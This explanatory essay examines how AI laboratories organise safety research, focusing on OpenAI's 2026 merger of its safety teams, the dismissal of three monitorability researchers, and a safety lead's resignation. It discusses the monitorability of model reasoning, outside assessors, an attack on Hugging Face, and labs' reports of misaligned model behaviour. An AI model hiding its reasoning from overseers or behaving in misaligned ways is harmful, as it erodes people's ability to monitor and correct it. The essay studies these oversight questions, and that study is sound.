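Safe Superintelligence went furthest in combining safety work with AI development. Sutskever founded it with two partners in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. They planned to work on safety and capabilities together, and to build a safe superintelligence before selling anything else. They thought having no products would protect both kinds of work from short-term commercial pressure. But it also means the company can't learn from users as its competitors do, and in November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now saw more value in releasing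 AI gradually.

Two older cases had little to do with AGI. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of its ethics and society team into other groups, while executives wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. It laid off the rest the following March but kept a central office that sets rules for responsible AI. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and sent most of its members to the generative AI group. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was a prominent sceptic about language models leading to human-level AI. These teams worked on different problems from Superalignment, but a company evidently doesn't have to expect AGI soon to move safety staff into product groups.

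| Laboratory | Stated timeline | Structure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027 | All safety teams under one head, within research | Pachocki's essay; Chen's memo |
| Anthropic | AI as capable as all humans within two years of January 2026 | Alignment Science beside separate Safeguards teams | Amodei; the company's descriptions of its teams |
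| Google DeepMind | AGI plausible by 2030 | AGI safety and Gemini safety as teams in one organisation; responsibility staff in Global Affairs | Shah and colleagues; the company's 2024 account; DIGITIMES |
| Safe Superintelligence | AI that learns as well as people in 5 to 20 years from November 2025 | Safety and capabilities together, with no intermediate products | The founders' announcement; Sutskever's interview |

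These forecasts concern different milestones, and a leader's public forecast may differ from the one the company uses for planning. But leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic both expect very fast progress, and the two companies organise their safety work differently. Sutskever gave the longest timeline in the table, and his company has the most thoroughly merged structure. Timelines may still influence each laboratory, but they don't determine how it should arrange its teams.

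### What researchers gain from merging

Safety researchers have the best chance of changing a model before its developers have decided how to build it. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, the OpenAI safety researcher Mikita Balesni posted a link to the proposal in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. Balesni later wrote a similar proposal and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

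An outsider could write the proposal, but it took an employee to bring it to the people who choose the designs. Balesni's access still didn't get him what he wanted, and in September OpenAI released Astra, which was less monitorable than the model before it.

Researchers also need the newest models and enough computing power to study them, and a separate team may get neither. In 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported Leike's complaint that Superalignment was "struggling for compute". A team short of compute can choose its own questions but may be unable to run the experiments that would answer them.

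A merged team should also get feedback sooner. If a monitor's designer sits with the people training the model, they can tell each other about a failure the same afternoon, and a fix can go into the next training run. This helps only if the company acts on what it learns. Miles Brundage, the former head of AGI Readiness, said in October that he regretted helping to popularise iterative deployment. In posts quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, he objected that companies release models with known flaws, which speeds up shipping but teaches little. An OpenAI employee known as roon replied that iterative deployment had been a massive success, and that if further scaling was now too dangerous, people would have learned this because of it.

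A laboratory could provide all of these benefits without merging its teams, by giving alignment researchers access to every model in training, a fixed share of computing power, and a seat in design meetings. But busy developers can ignore a request from another department, and a laboratory can easily withhold computing power it has promised, as the Superalignment team found. Merging the teams puts them under a common manager, who can at least order people to cooperate. How much this helps depends on how badly the teams were cooperating before.

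### What they can lose

In a merged organisation, long-term research projects, which usually have no deadline, may compete for people with launches, which always have one. A manager can easily postpone the research by a month for one launch and again for the next, and it can disappear without anyone deciding against it.

Launch dates can also affect how carefully a company handles unreleased models. On 29 October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about two OpenAI employees who had told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The employees warned them months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the lawmakers took this account from The New York Times.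 The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter.

If the story is accurate, it is good evidence that release dates can take priority over safety staff's warnings, but poor evidence against merging. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported the merger on 11 July, the day the attack began. The warnings came months earlier, so the pressure to ship was already strong when OpenAI's safety teams were more separate.

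Sharing a team may also make it harder for researchers to object. Someone whose promotion depends on the head of a model project has a reason to understate their doubts, and a manager responsible for both research and safety has to settle conflicts between the two privately. One such conflict arose in August over METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, worried that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry.

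An independent head of safety might have argued for more access, but might not have won it. Anthropic, which keeps its teams more separate, also protects its designs. When it gave METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems in October, it told employees not to share model architectures with METR because it thought the risk of a leak was high.

Having a separate team doesn't guarantee safety researchers standing within a company either. OpenAI's Superalignment team had its own name and famous leaders, but by the time the company closed it in May 2024, one of its researchers had resigned and OpenAI had reportedly fired two more over alleged leaks. Transformer found that only three of the ten people who had contributed to a December 2023 announcement of grants for superalignment research, excluding administrative and communications staff, were still at OpenAI.

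The merged organisation has also stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. But it did so a few weeks after the Hugging Face reports, when releasing a badly aligned model would have been unusually embarrassing, so we can't infer what it would do without that pressure.

### Arrangements in between

A laboratory can put distinct groups in one organisation, as Google DeepMind did in 2024. People working on AGI and on Gemini can then share tools and results while keeping separate goals. How well this protects slow research depends on the person in charge, who can still move everyone to the next launch in an emergency. Such emergencies may be frequent if the laboratory launches products often.

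A laboratory could also rotate people. Suppose it releases a model every eight weeks and has all its long-term researchers help for the last three. If they need another week to get back into their own work, they lose half their time. If instead a quarter of them at a time work only on releases for six months, then return to research for eighteen, each loses a little over a quarter of their time. The releases get a third less help from them, which is a drawback if the next model is dangerous, but the researchers who come back know how current models fail. Rotation works less well for specialists such as mathematicians, who may have little to contribute to six months of release testing.

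By April 2025, OpenAI had spread its preparedness work over several teams and put governance under a Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders rotate after one-year terms. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the rotation would balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives" (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). A short term could make leaders more willing to hold up a model, since they have no permanent post to lose. It could also make them less willing, if in a few months they will be working for someone whose model they held up.

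The arguments on both sides seem to favour sharing the research but leaving the decision on whether a model is safe enough to people whose pay and promotion don't depend on launching it. Everyone who studies how models hide their intentions would have access to the same models, data and internal discussions. The dissenting reports in OpenAI's training guidelines partly provide this independence, although the chief scientist is among the senior reviewers.

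Outside assessors are even more independent because they don't work for the laboratory, but they depend on it for access. OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, and METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. Assessors also need employees who will talk to them frankly, and by then OpenAI had fired three people who often did so.

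### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* traced the investigation to a September article about Astra's design, which OpenAI is said to have treated as a possible leak. The company suspected the three of passing design details to Greenblatt. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with him. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the reporters.

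All three had worked on monitorability. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, with Wang among the co-authors, arguing that companies should preserve people's ability to read a model's reasoning. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, denying that they were the source of the article. They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models, and support open discussion between its researchers and other safety organisations. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces these recommendations.

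Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but had given him no details and put nothing in writing. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job" (quoted in The Indian Express, 2026). Wang said that OpenAI had fired her for opening an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she had asked OpenAI to remove that access. She said she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem.

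Balesni made a broader accusation in his own post, saying he believed OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI rejects this. Its research leaders wrote on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the letter. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that they agreed with the letter about monitorability. They gave no further details because they generally keep employment matters private.

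Outsiders can't tell who is right. Mowshowitz accepts that a company may have good legal reasons for saying little about people it has fired, but a company that does so is asking the public to trust an investigation that nobody else can examine. He also points out that OpenAI would have praised the three recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them. Balesni has allowed for a less sinister explanation, saying that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

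The case does show a conflict of priorities, even on OpenAI's account. Keeping models monitorable requires discussing how companies design them, and those designs are among a company's most valuable secrets. Balesni wanted an industry-wide agreement, so he had to talk to people outside OpenAI. He says he had permission and removed the secrets first. OpenAI decided that protecting its information mattered more than keeping three researchers whose work it says it values. If the researchers did break clear rules, many companies would have done the same.

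The merger is much harder to blame for the dismissals. OpenAI had already fired a Superalignment researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024, when Superalignment was still a separate team. He was fired over an alleged leak to outside researchers, which he disputed. The later dismissals did come less than three months after the merger, and Korbak learned of his in a meeting with the head of safety, which might suggest a connection.

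The letter says that colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had been normal at OpenAI "until last week", which dates the change to the dismissals rather than the July merger. It asks for clear rules on working with outside organisations, and none of its three recommendations is for a separate safety team.

They worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to keep auditors out. That hasn't happened so far, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Their other fear is harder to check. Wang expected employees to be too afraid to tell auditors what was really happening, and an auditor who hears no complaints can't easily tell whether employees are afraid or content.

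### David Robinson's resignation

Robinson worked in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, which was the side of the old division closer to product launches. He led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major releases. In an October essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

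This is what critics of merged teams would predict, and Robinson had seen a dozen launches from the inside. But he blamed OpenAI's culture, and nearly all of his three and a half years there came before the merger. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quoted him describing an approach to safety that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", an attitude people can take into any team.

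Mediafax's *Un responsabil cu siguranța de la OpenAI a demisionat* reported that he considered the recent incidents with AI agents typical of the whole industry, not just OpenAI, given how fast people in it work. Anthropic, whose teams are more separate, has also reported misaligned behaviour by its models. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic puts considerable effort into its safety culture, but he has met staff there who expect to muddle through because they are better at operations than their rivals. If attitudes vary that much inside one company, its formal structure can't explain them all.

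Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment at OpenAI, called Robinson's criticism substantive but suggested another cause. He thought models had become so much more capable that practices good enough for those of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. On this view, OpenAI could have kept its old teams and still had the same failures.

Robinson, who had spent years preparing launches, wanted AI companies to hire safety experts from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. He also wanted new science to make sure that models choose safely when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before anyone builds much more capable systems. He told the interviewer Ezra Klein that alignment was "a science problem" rather than an engineering one, because researchers don't yet know how to do it. Launches tend to interrupt this kind of research, so a laboratory that agreed with him would have to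 protect some researchers' time from its release schedule. It could do that inside a merged team or outside one.
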